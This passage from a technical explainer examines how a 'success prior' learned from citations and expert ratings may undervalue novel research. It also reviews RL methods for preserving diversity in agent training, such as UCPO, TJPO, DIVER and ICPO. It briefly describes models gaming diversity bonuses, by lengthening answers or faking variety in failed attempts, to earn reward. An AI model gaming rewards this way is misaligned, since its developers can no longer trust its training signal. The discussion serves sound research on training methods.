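A success prior learns from what people have already counted as success. If reviewers and readers undervalue new ideas, the prior will score them too low. For research, the record consists mostly of scientists' judgments and citation counts, and several large studies have examined both. None trained an agent on the record, so they show what a prior could learn but not how an agent would respond to that prior.

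### Ideas that resemble the judge's own

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate AI-generated ideas based on their own recent papers. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints, 68 percent of them in biology, 20 percent in medicine, 9 percent in social science and 3 percent in chemistry. A language model extracted each paper's research question, background and hypotheses. Then 26 models, including the one that did the extraction, proposed hypotheses from only the question and background. Each scientist received five clearly different hypotheses and rated each from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true and their own willingness to adopt it.

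Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists, of whom 6,749 (about 6 percent) took part, and 5,259 of these supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in career length, publications, citations, earlier use of AI and research topics. The two groups could still have differed in ways nobody measured, such as their interest in AI.

The analysis compared ideas rated by the same scientist, so it doesn't matter that some scientists give higher scores than others. In each row of the table, one feature changes and the others stay constant.

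| Difference between two ideas | Change in willingness to adopt |
|---|---|
| One point more likely to be true | +0.31 |
| One point more feasible | +0.13 |
| One point more novel | +0.12 |
| 0.1 more similar to the scientist's own hypothesis | +0.13 |

Scientists valued novelty, but an idea needed about 2.6 extra points of it to make up for being one point less likely to be true. Bao and colleagues call similarity the strongest single influence because its coefficient is 1.28. That coefficient is the effect of a whole unit of similarity, roughly the difference between unrelated and identical texts. A rise of about 0.25 in similarity has the same effect as one extra point of probability.

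Scientists also rated ideas closer to their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. When these effects are included, a 0.1 rise in similarity goes with about 0.23 points more willingness to adopt. Some of this may be sound judgment, because the scientists had already studied their own hypotheses and had reason to believe similar ones. The 0.13 points in the table are harder to justify, because they remain even when a scientist gives two ideas the same three ratings. The familiar idea may suit the scientist's skills and equipment, which is a good reason for that scientist to adopt it but not for a prior to score it higher for everyone.

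The survey measured how closely proposals resembled each scientist's own work, not a field's past successes. But if scientists favour work like their own, their combined scores could favour proposals that resemble those successes. Suppose 80 of 100 judges work on electronic sensors for water testing, 20 work on chemical strips and none works on living cells. Each judge adds 0.26 points to proposals that use their own approach. On average, sensor proposals gain 0.21 points, strip proposals gain 0.05 and living-cell proposals gain nothing. A prior fitted to these scores would favour the most common approach, although no judge intended this.

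Fields differed only slightly. One extra point of probability raised willingness by 0.33 in biology and medicine and by 0.27 in social science. Bao and colleagues suggest that costly experiments make life scientists more cautious, but they didn't test this. They found no clear differences between fields in how much scientists valued novelty or similarity.

A developer can score novelty separately and decide how much it should count, rather than copy the scientists' overall preferences. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model to predict novelty, feasibility and probability separately, and left out willingness to adopt. In biology, the model was right 69 percent of the time about which idea a scientist had rated as more novel.

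### How similar the models' ideas were

The survey also found that the 19 models that answered without first reasoning at length produced the most similar ideas. Reasoning models' ideas differed more from one another, from the other models' ideas and from the scientists' own. Ideas from the same company's models weren't noticeably more alike than ideas from different companies' models. A developer who filled a record with ideas from several non-reasoning models might therefore get little variety.

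All the models were less likely than scientists to propose that an effect does not exist. Bao and colleagues think this is because journals rarely publish such results. A success prior fitted to published papers would have the same gap. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Citations after three years and after fifteen

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 research articles from 2001 for 15 years. To measure a paper's novelty, they looked for pairs of journals in its reference list that no paper since 1980 had cited together. They gave more weight to pairs with little in common:

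novelty = Σ (1 − cos(i, j))

The sum runs over the new pairs, and cos(i, j) is high when papers tend to cite journals i and j alongside the same other journals. About 89 percent of papers contained no new pair. The table compares them with *highly novel* papers, which scored in the top 1 percent of their field, and *moderately novel* papers, which had at least one new pair but scored lower.

| Compared with papers that had no new pair | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
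|---|---|---|
| Less likely to be in the most-cited 1 percent | in windows under 5 years | in windows under 3 years |
| More likely to be there | from year 9 | from year 4 |
| Odds of being there after 15 years | +13% | +57% |
| The same, counting only citations from other fields | +37% | +95% |
| The same, counting only citations from its own field | −10% | no clear difference |
| Journal's impact factor (average recent citations per paper) | −10% | −17% |

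Highly novel papers received about 16 percent more citations on average, but they were more likely to be in the least-cited tenth of their field as well as the most-cited tenth. The delay did not appear in the arts and humanities, where the database covers fewer journals.

*Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found a delay, using a different measure of novelty on 733,648 physics papers. Of the papers that took longest to be recognised, 59 percent were novel, compared with 38 percent of those recognised immediately. Moderately novel papers were more likely to have a high impact than the most radical ones.

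Carayol, Lahatte and Llopis (2019), in *The Right Job and the Job Right*, measured novelty by unusual pairs of keywords in more than ten million papers. Highly novel papers received over 40 percent more citations, had less variable results once published, and appeared more often in top journals. The last two findings contradict Wang and colleagues. The different measures may explain part of the disagreement, because keywords describe a paper's question, while the references Wang and colleagues used describe the work it draws on. Both studies found that published novel work does well in the end, so the dispute is mainly about how journals treat it.

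The effect on citations also depends on the kind of novelty. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) found that introducing a new topic had no clear effect on citations over five years. The paper argues that new topics attract more citations when other researchers take them up, but its estimate of that effect is too uncertain to show whether this is true. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) found that, among 15,322 articles in *Nature Communications*, those whose only novelty was in their results received more citations than those that combined new theory, methods and results.

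### What a reward model would learn from early citations

Tong and colleagues' citation judge was trained on pairs of papers of similar age, so a paper couldn't win only because it was older. But matching by age doesn't correct for papers that gain citations slowly at first. Suppose a sensor paper and a living-cell paper appear in the same month. The sensor paper gains 15 citations a year for four years, then 5 a year. The living-cell paper gains 5 a year for four years, then 15 a year. As in Tong and colleagues' training data, a pair gets no label if its citation counts are too close.

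| Years counted | Sensor paper | Living-cell paper | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 15 | sensors better |
| 5 | 65 | 35 | sensors better |
| 8 | 80 | 80 | none, pair dropped |
| 15 | 115 | 185 | living cells better |

A reward model trained on three-year citation counts would learn to give the higher score to the paper that eventually has less influence. Ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal this. If 1 percent of papers are highly novel, only about 2 percent of random pairs contain one, so the model could get every such pair wrong and lose only about two percentage points of accuracy. If the test also used early citations, the model would lose nothing, because the test labels would contain the same mistake.

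A longer window also has drawbacks. At the end of 2026, a developer who wanted 15 years of citations could use only papers from 2011 or earlier, which contain little information about current methods. Highly novel papers also gained no clear advantage in citations from their own field, even after 15 years, so a longer window wouldn't help much if the developer counted only those citations.

A model trained only on which of two papers wins would also learn little about the advantage. Odds that are 57 percent higher raise a paper's chance of reaching the top 1 percent from 1 percent to only about 1.6 percent.

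### How far experts agree

Expert judgments are available much sooner than citations, but experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement reached 68 percent when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. For the final benchmark of 92 pairs, they also required a gap of two points on a five-point scale, and estimated agreement at 77 percent. Much of the improvement came from leaving out harder cases, since agreement after discussion was 49 percent across all levels of confidence.

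The researchers disagreed most often, in 23 percent of cases, because they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In another 21 percent, they weighted importance, practicality and novelty differently. In 17 percent, one of them had misread the proposal.

Low agreement doesn't mean that there is nothing to learn. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently identifies it with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability

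q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53 percent implies that q is about 0.62, and agreement of 77 percent implies about 0.87. With enough labels, a reward model can average out independent errors, but not shared ones. If every researcher distrusts living cells for the same bad reason, their labels will agree even though they are wrong.

The researchers in *TASTE* tended to prefer proposals that language models scored as more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and less practical (−0.29 to −0.42). They didn't have to carry out the proposals they judged, whereas the scientists in the survey had to say whether they would adopt an idea. The benchmark is also small, and each correlation covers only one feature. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that every set of expert labels favours familiar work.

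### Whether models can recognise novelty

One way to protect new ideas would be to identify them before scoring them with the prior. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing novelty checks, most of them from AI research systems. A language model rewrote 95 recent papers as 380 disguised proposals, which a good check should reject. It also wrote 400 new ideas, which a good check should accept because at least one of each idea's contributions later appeared in papers by human researchers. Checks that rejected more of the disguised proposals also tended to reject more of the new ideas.

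Liu and colleagues built a more precise check called ClaimNov. It splits a proposal into separate claims and, for each one, finds the closest earlier claims and rates how fully they cover it. A language model uses this evidence to decide whether the proposal is new. ClaimNov rejected 97 percent of the copies and only 1.5 percent of the new ideas. Without the evidence about each claim, the model wrongly rejected 11.8 percent of the new ideas.

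The test was easier than real use in some ways. Each check received a short list of earlier papers, so it didn't have to search the whole literature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the new ideas and the disguises and made ClaimNov's final decisions. Other researchers soon reached the same new ideas, so the test doesn't cover ideas too unusual for anyone else to have tried.

Recognising a copy is also different from judging how new an idea is. In the survey, language models' novelty scores never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores. When three models compared two ideas, they chose the one the scientist had rated more novel 53 to 61 percent of the time, and rewording the question could change their answers. A check like ClaimNov might therefore establish that nobody has proposed a particular living-cell test, but not how original the test is or whether it would work.

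### The case for preferring familiar work

Preferring familiar work is not a bias if familiar work is better. Researchers have already removed many of the faults from established methods, and most untested ones may fail. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which patents that combined technologies in unusual ways received fewer citations on average, although their results varied more. They also cite a study that found fewer citations for publications that combined medical topics in unusual ways.

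Wang and colleagues reply that low quality could explain why novel papers start slowly and appear in lower-ranked journals, but not why they later overtake other papers. This argument is good for published papers but weaker for proposals, because many bad new ideas may never be published. Carayol and colleagues likewise suspect that much of the risk of novel work lies in getting it published.

Suppose researchers write 100 sensor proposals, of which 40 are good, and 100 living-cell proposals, of which 10 are good. Journals publish all the good work and 20 of the weak sensor projects, but none of the weak living-cell projects. All the published living-cell papers are then good, compared with two-thirds of the published sensor papers. Yet a prior of 0.4 for sensor proposals and 0.1 for living-cell proposals would be accurate for the average proposal of each kind.

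Although this prior is accurate, it gives the ten good living-cell proposals the same low score as the 90 bad ones, so an agent rewarded by it would learn to avoid them all. A laboratory that could test many proposals cheaply might prefer to keep the living-cell ideas and find the good ones.

### Separating accuracy from bias

Wang and colleagues describe an experiment at an American medical school in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. The scores alone don't show whether the proposals deserved them.

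A fairer test would compare new and familiar proposals that received the same score. Suppose a prior gives a score of 0.3 to 160 familiar sensor proposals and 160 new living-cell proposals, and laboratories carry out all of them. If 30 percent of each group succeed, the prior is accurate for both. If 45 percent of the living-cell projects succeed, it has undervalued them. A test of this size would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30 and 45 percent.

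Existing records rarely contain these results, because funders usually reject low-scoring proposals and nobody learns how they would have turned out. To collect them, a funder would have to fund a random sample of proposals at every score. The people who assess the results shouldn't know the original scores. They would also need a measure that doesn't depend on early popularity, such as whether the finished test detects lead at the legal limit.

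Developers could collect such data fairly quickly in machine learning, where a computer cluster can run hundreds of proposed experiments automatically. Collecting it for water tests would take years and hundreds of laboratory projects.

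## Experiments on keeping the guidance without the narrowing

A developer may want a success prior's guidance even if its record of past successes undervalues new work. Researchers have tested several ways to keep an agent's behaviour varied during training. Most of these tests involved no success prior and used mathematics problems, where a program can check every answer. Most of the methods use that check, so they may work differently when a fallible judge replaces it.

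### Giving rare successes more weight

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the remedy that Lochab and colleagues propose for GRPO's pull towards common solutions, keeps the total push on correct answers the same but moves some of it to rarer ones. The advantage of correct answer i becomes

A_i = n A⁺ w_i, with w_i = (1 − τ)/n + τ(1/π_i) / Σ(1/π_j)

Here n is the number of correct answers in the group, A⁺ is their advantage under GRPO, π_i is the agent's probability of writing answer i, and τ sets the strength of the change.

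Suppose a group contains three successful sensor proposals and one successful strip proposal, and the agent is three times as likely to write a given sensor proposal as the strip proposal. Under GRPO, each proposal gets an advantage of A⁺. With τ at 0.5, the strip proposal's advantage rises to 1.5A⁺ and each sensor proposal's falls to 0.83A⁺, which reduces the sensor proposals' total from 3A⁺ to 2.5A⁺.

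Lochab and colleagues prove that the best policy under their objective spreads its probability evenly over all correct solutions, but the training update may not reach that policy. If each solution has its own logit, the leading solution's average gain is multiplied by 1 − τ but doesn't reverse, because the advantages in a group still add up to zero. In the example, the leading solution gains half as fast.

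Even so, the method helped in practice. The table shows average success on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO, 1 attempt | UCPO, 1 attempt | GRPO, 64 attempts | UCPO, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

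UCPO raised scores by 3.5 to 4.8 points when models had 64 attempts at each problem. When they had one attempt, only the smallest model lost much accuracy. Correct solutions to the same problem also had less in common, with the share of equations that appeared in only one of them rising from 0.182 to 0.215.

Differential Smoothing, from Gai and colleagues, treats correct and wrong answers in opposite ways:

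- a correct answer's advantage becomes A_i − γ_p ln π_i
- a wrong answer's advantage becomes A_i + γ_n ln π_i

Since ln π_i is negative, an improbable answer gains more if correct and loses more if wrong than a probable one. On an arithmetic puzzle, Gai and colleagues set γ_p to 0.03 and γ_n to 0.01. A correct answer with a log-probability of −60 then gains 1.8, while one at −20 gains 0.6. If both are wrong, the first loses 0.6 and the second loses 0.2.

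On mathematics benchmarks, Differential Smoothing raised the success rate by 0.2 to 2.9 points with one attempt and by 0.5 to 6.7 points with 64 attempts. With 8,192 attempts, GRPO's success rate was 3.8 points lower than the starting model's, while Differential Smoothing's was 1.6 points higher.

The penalty for wrong answers could do harm on open-ended tasks. If a judge mistakenly rejects a living-cell proposal, that proposal loses three times as much in this example as a rejected familiar one. A success prior used as the judge would probably wrongly reject unfamiliar work most often. The developer could keep only the bonus for successes, although Gai and colleagues got better results with both the bonus and the penalty when a program checked the answers.

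A plain entropy bonus needs no judge, but it encourages variety in bad answers as well as good ones. Gai and colleagues found that it helped only when problems had many solutions:

| Average number of distinct correct solutions | Change in success within eight attempts |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | −9.0% |
| 3.7 | −6.0% |
| 6.5 | +1.0% |
| 15.7 | +3.4% |

Research questions usually have many possible answers, so this pattern is a reason to use an entropy bonus for them. But the pattern comes from only four tasks, all with checkable answers.

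### Paying for varied routes

*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer choose what should vary between attempts, to avoid rewarding agents just for changing their wording. For the household game ALFWorld, one choice was how often the agent went to each location. The method, TJPO, measures how far each attempt's pattern of visits is from the others in its group, standardises these distances within the group, multiplies them by a weight λ and adds them to the usual advantages.

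With λ at 0.3, the measure of variety in locations rose from 0.086 to 0.132, while the success rate fell from 91.6 to 90.5 percent. Rewarding a varied mix of actions lowered success further, to 86.8 percent. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, TJPO raised variety in movement patterns more than fourfold and variety in the squares visited more than fivefold. The two agents solved 84 and 81 percent of the puzzles. Penalising repeated words in the ordinary ALFWorld agent's output barely changed the variety of its routes.

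Fu and colleagues also tested whether the variety was useful. They chose 15 ALFWorld tasks that an agent could complete with objects from either of two kinds of location. They then either told the agent to avoid one kind of location or made that kind unavailable. TJPO used a λ of 0.5 in this test.

| Agent | Ordinary task | Location forbidden | Location unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the variety reward | 99.2% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
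| TJPO | 97.5% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

The TJPO agent did better when its usual route was closed, but slightly worse on the ordinary tasks. Each agent came from a single training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

TJPO also rewards variety in failed attempts. If every attempt in a group fails, they all have the same outcome, so training reinforces the most unusual ones. Standardising the distances keeps this effect strong even when the attempts barely differ. This rarely matters in ALFWorld, where agents succeed nine times in ten, but a research agent that almost always fails might learn mainly to fail in different ways.

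### When the bonus pays for wrong answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, tested for this danger on mathematics problems. Their method, DIVER, gives an answer a bonus for differing in wording or equations from the others in its group. It caps the bonus, reduces its weight during training and gives it only to correct answers.

On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.7 percent when trained with a version of GRPO, 42.3 percent with the bonus for wording and 43.0 percent with the bonus for equations. On tests outside mathematics, it averaged 55.2, 58.4 and 56.5 percent, respectively.

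When Hu and colleagues gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, accuracy on the test problems fell sharply. The answers also became much longer, because the model could get a larger bonus by writing more. A penalty for length stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor.

Hu and colleagues' bonus favours varied correct answers over repetitive ones, because the finished answer's diversity score stays in the total reward. They present the bonus as potential-based shaping, but that would leave the best policy unchanged. The protection comes from giving wrong answers no reward, however unusual they are. PIPETTE's reward for new attack strategies has the same protection.

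This protection is weaker when a judge decides which proposals to accept. If the judge accepts some bad proposals because they sound original, the agent earns both the ordinary reward and a bonus for being unusual on each one. The cap limits how much the bonus adds, but it doesn't reduce how often the judge accepts bad proposals.

### Variety during training and variety in use

A laboratory may want an agent to try many approaches during training, or to offer many after it. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, designed a separate bonus for each goal. Both bonuses depend only on the final answer to a mathematics problem, not on the reasoning before it.

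The *historical* bonus encourages answers that the agent has rarely given to the same question. In its simplest form, it is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the answer has appeared during training. This version helped the agent solve more training questions but did not reliably help on new ones. Subtracting a constant from it worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer's first three appearances and negative after the fourth.

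The *batch* bonus is a penalty that lowers an attempt's reward each time another attempt in the group gives the same answer. An agent could avoid this penalty by giving the same eight different answers in every group. It could earn the historical bonus by giving one new answer eight times in one group, then another new answer eight times in the next.

The historical bonus solved more training questions, while the batch bonus gave better results at the end of training when many attempts were allowed. On unsolved questions, groups of eight attempts contained 4.8 different answers under GRPO, 4.9 with the historical bonus and 5.4 with the batch bonus. The historical bonus would suit a laboratory that hopes to find a single good living-cell method during training, and the batch bonus would suit a laboratory that wants ten different proposals afterwards.

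Both bonuses could reward wrong answers, yet they improved results, which seems to contradict the DIVER experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can't make a numerical answer look new by adding text. Song and colleagues also excluded the final answer's tokens from the update, so that the model couldn't earn the bonus just by learning to write odd numbers. Rewarding variety in failures may therefore do less harm when variety is hard to fake.

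Variety would be easier to fake in research proposals. The mathematics questions averaged fewer than 50 different answers each, so counting them was practical. But almost every proposal is a new text, so another model would first have to group proposals by approach. Song and colleagues limit their method to tasks with checkable answers and few possible outcomes.

They also found that ordinary training reduced variety on questions the agent had never solved, apparently because habits from solved questions carried over. An agent trained mostly on easy proposals might become less inventive on hard ones for the same reason.

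### Adding successes from outside

Reweighting can't help with a solution the agent never writes. In *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Barke (2026) obtained such solutions by giving a copy of the model part of the answer as a hint. They then trained the model to produce the successful attempts without the hint.

The experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 500 mathematics problems that it solved about 2 percent of the time. For roughly the first half of training, the agent without hints did better than the agents with hints, but by the end it had fallen behind. Given many attempts, it solved fewer test problems than the starting model, while the agents trained with hints solved more. Kim and Barke explain that the agent without hints kept reinforcing its few early successes, while the others saw successes they could not have produced alone.

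Hints also change how much each answer counts in training. If an answer has probability π without the hint and q with it, training effectively multiplies its reward by q/π. Suppose two answers are both correct, and the hint raises the probability of the first from 1 to 10 percent and lowers that of the second from 4 to 2 percent. The first then counts ten times as much as before, and the second half as much.

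Guidance can help an agent find a rare solution or keep it from finding a better one. In a small simulation, Kim and Barke used guidance that favoured solutions worth 0.5 over solutions worth 1. The guided agent got stuck at 0.5, while an agent without guidance found the better solutions. Hints from funded sensor projects could likewise keep the water-testing agent from finding better solutions, whereas hints from another laboratory's living-cell project could give it its first successes with that method.

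Multiplying each hinted success by π/q would restore the original rewards, but the multipliers can grow large enough to destabilise training. Kim and Barke reduced this problem by repeatedly copying or dropping unfinished attempts according to their multipliers. The corrected agent also improved when given many attempts, but its improvement with one attempt was small enough to be due to chance.

Attempts made with hints still need to be checked. A program confirmed which of them had reached the right answer, but a judge evaluating proposals might prefer those that resembled the hint.

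### Fading the prior out

A developer could use a success prior early in training, when the agent needs guidance most, and then withdraw it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar schedule in *Think Outside the Policy*. In their method, ICPO, the model makes eight ordinary attempts at each mathematics problem and one more after seeing a worked example. If the guided attempt is correct, it replaces one of the others. A variant also gives guided successes a bonus that starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0.

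| Training | 1.7 billion parameters, mathematics | 1.7 billion, other subjects | 8 billion, mathematics | 8 billion, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4% | 59.0% | 63.5% | 72.9% |
| Guided attempts | 52.5% | 57.1% | 65.7% | 74.3% |
| Guided attempts and fading bonus | 51.4% | 59.7% | 65.0% | 75.3% |

The bonus slightly lowered scores in mathematics and raised them in other subjects. These results come from comparing a fading bonus with no bonus, so they can't show whether fading was better than keeping the bonus constant. The guided attempts themselves seem to have preserved variety. On another 8-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues measured a success rate within 32 attempts of 74.9 percent with guided attempts and 68.3 percent with GRPO.

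The schedule for reducing extra rewards can matter a good deal. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) compared several schedules for an agent that answers questions by searching. A linear decline did worst, lowering accuracy by an average of 2.35 points, apparently because the rewards faded too early. *LaGEA* (2025) instead reduces the added reward as a robot succeeds more often. *Self-Credit* (2026) gradually weakens a penalty for repeated failed searches, so that the agent can explore more later. None of these comparisons of schedules measured variety.

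Fading the prior doesn't bring back options the agent has already abandoned. In the earlier calculation with two equally good solutions, a frozen prior of constant weight took the agent from 55:45 to 90:10 in 200 units of time. If the prior's weight falls steadily to zero over the same period, the agent reaches only 77:23, but nothing then moves it back towards an even split. A refitted prior on the same schedule still takes the agent past 99:1 after about 106 units. Fading would therefore protect variety much better with a frozen prior than with a refitted one.

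### Treating unfamiliar steps as uncertain

A prior could also report how sure it is of each score. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a process reward model called BetaPRM to do this. Its training data came from a model that continued each partial solution 16 times, with a count of how many continuations reached the right answer. BetaPRM predicts the chance of success μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the prediction is more reliable. The uncertainty is

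σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

Suppose a familiar step has μ = 0.6 and κ = 99, while an unfamiliar one has μ = 0.5 and κ = 3. Their uncertainties are about 0.05 and 0.25. A cautious developer would subtract the uncertainty from μ, giving scores of 0.55 and 0.25. A developer looking for new ideas could add it instead, giving 0.65 and 0.75, so the unfamiliar step would rank first.

When choosing the best of 16 answers, Li and colleagues marked down those with many uncertain steps. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points over an ordinary process reward model, depending on the model they trained. In another experiment, they put extra computation into promising but uncertain partial solutions, which is closer to what an agent exploring new ideas needs. They used BetaPRM only to guide and select answers, so these results don't show how its scores would affect an agent trained on them.

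The best evidence from training is the older MURAL experiment, in which giving unfamiliar states a middling score helped simulated robots explore. Unfamiliar states may be harder to recognise with a language model. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) found that process reward models can be unreliable on new problems, especially those unlike their training data.

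It also identifies an error that more training data wouldn't remove. The scores estimate how often the model that produced the labels would succeed from a given step, but the agent in training may be better or worse at finishing the task. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives an example of a correct step, converting 212 in base three to 23, that received a low score because of the labelling model's limitations. If a labelling model fails in all 16 attempts to complete a living-cell proposal from a promising step, BetaPRM could become confident that the step is bad.

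### Keeping some attempts free of the prior

A developer could also score some attempts without the prior. These would need their own GRPO groups, because attempts with the added reward would have an unfair advantage if both kinds were compared in one group. In the groups scored without the prior, a successful living-cell proposal would receive as much reward as a successful sensor proposal.

However, the same agent writes both the scored and unscored attempts, so what it learns in one group affects the other. Suppose the prior has made the agent propose sensors 90 percent of the time. About 90 percent of its unscored proposals will use sensors too. If both solutions succeed equally often, refitting the prior only on the unscored successes gives almost the same prior as refitting it on all successes, so the feedback loop remains.

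Removing guidance from the prompt makes more difference, because it immediately changes what the agent writes. ICPO leaves at least seven of every eight attempts unguided, although the agent can still carry over habits from a guided attempt. ICPO also doesn't use the unguided attempts to fit a success prior, so it doesn't test whether refitting the prior only on those attempts would stop the feedback.

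A developer could break the loop by training a second agent on outcomes alone and refitting the prior only on that agent's successes. The first agent's preferences would then not affect its own prior. None of these experiments tried this. Training the second agent would roughly double the cost, and that agent could still narrow on its own, as the attackers rewarded only for success did. For research proposals, a judge would also have to decide which of the second agent's attempts had succeeded, so any preference the judge had for familiar work would still enter the prior.
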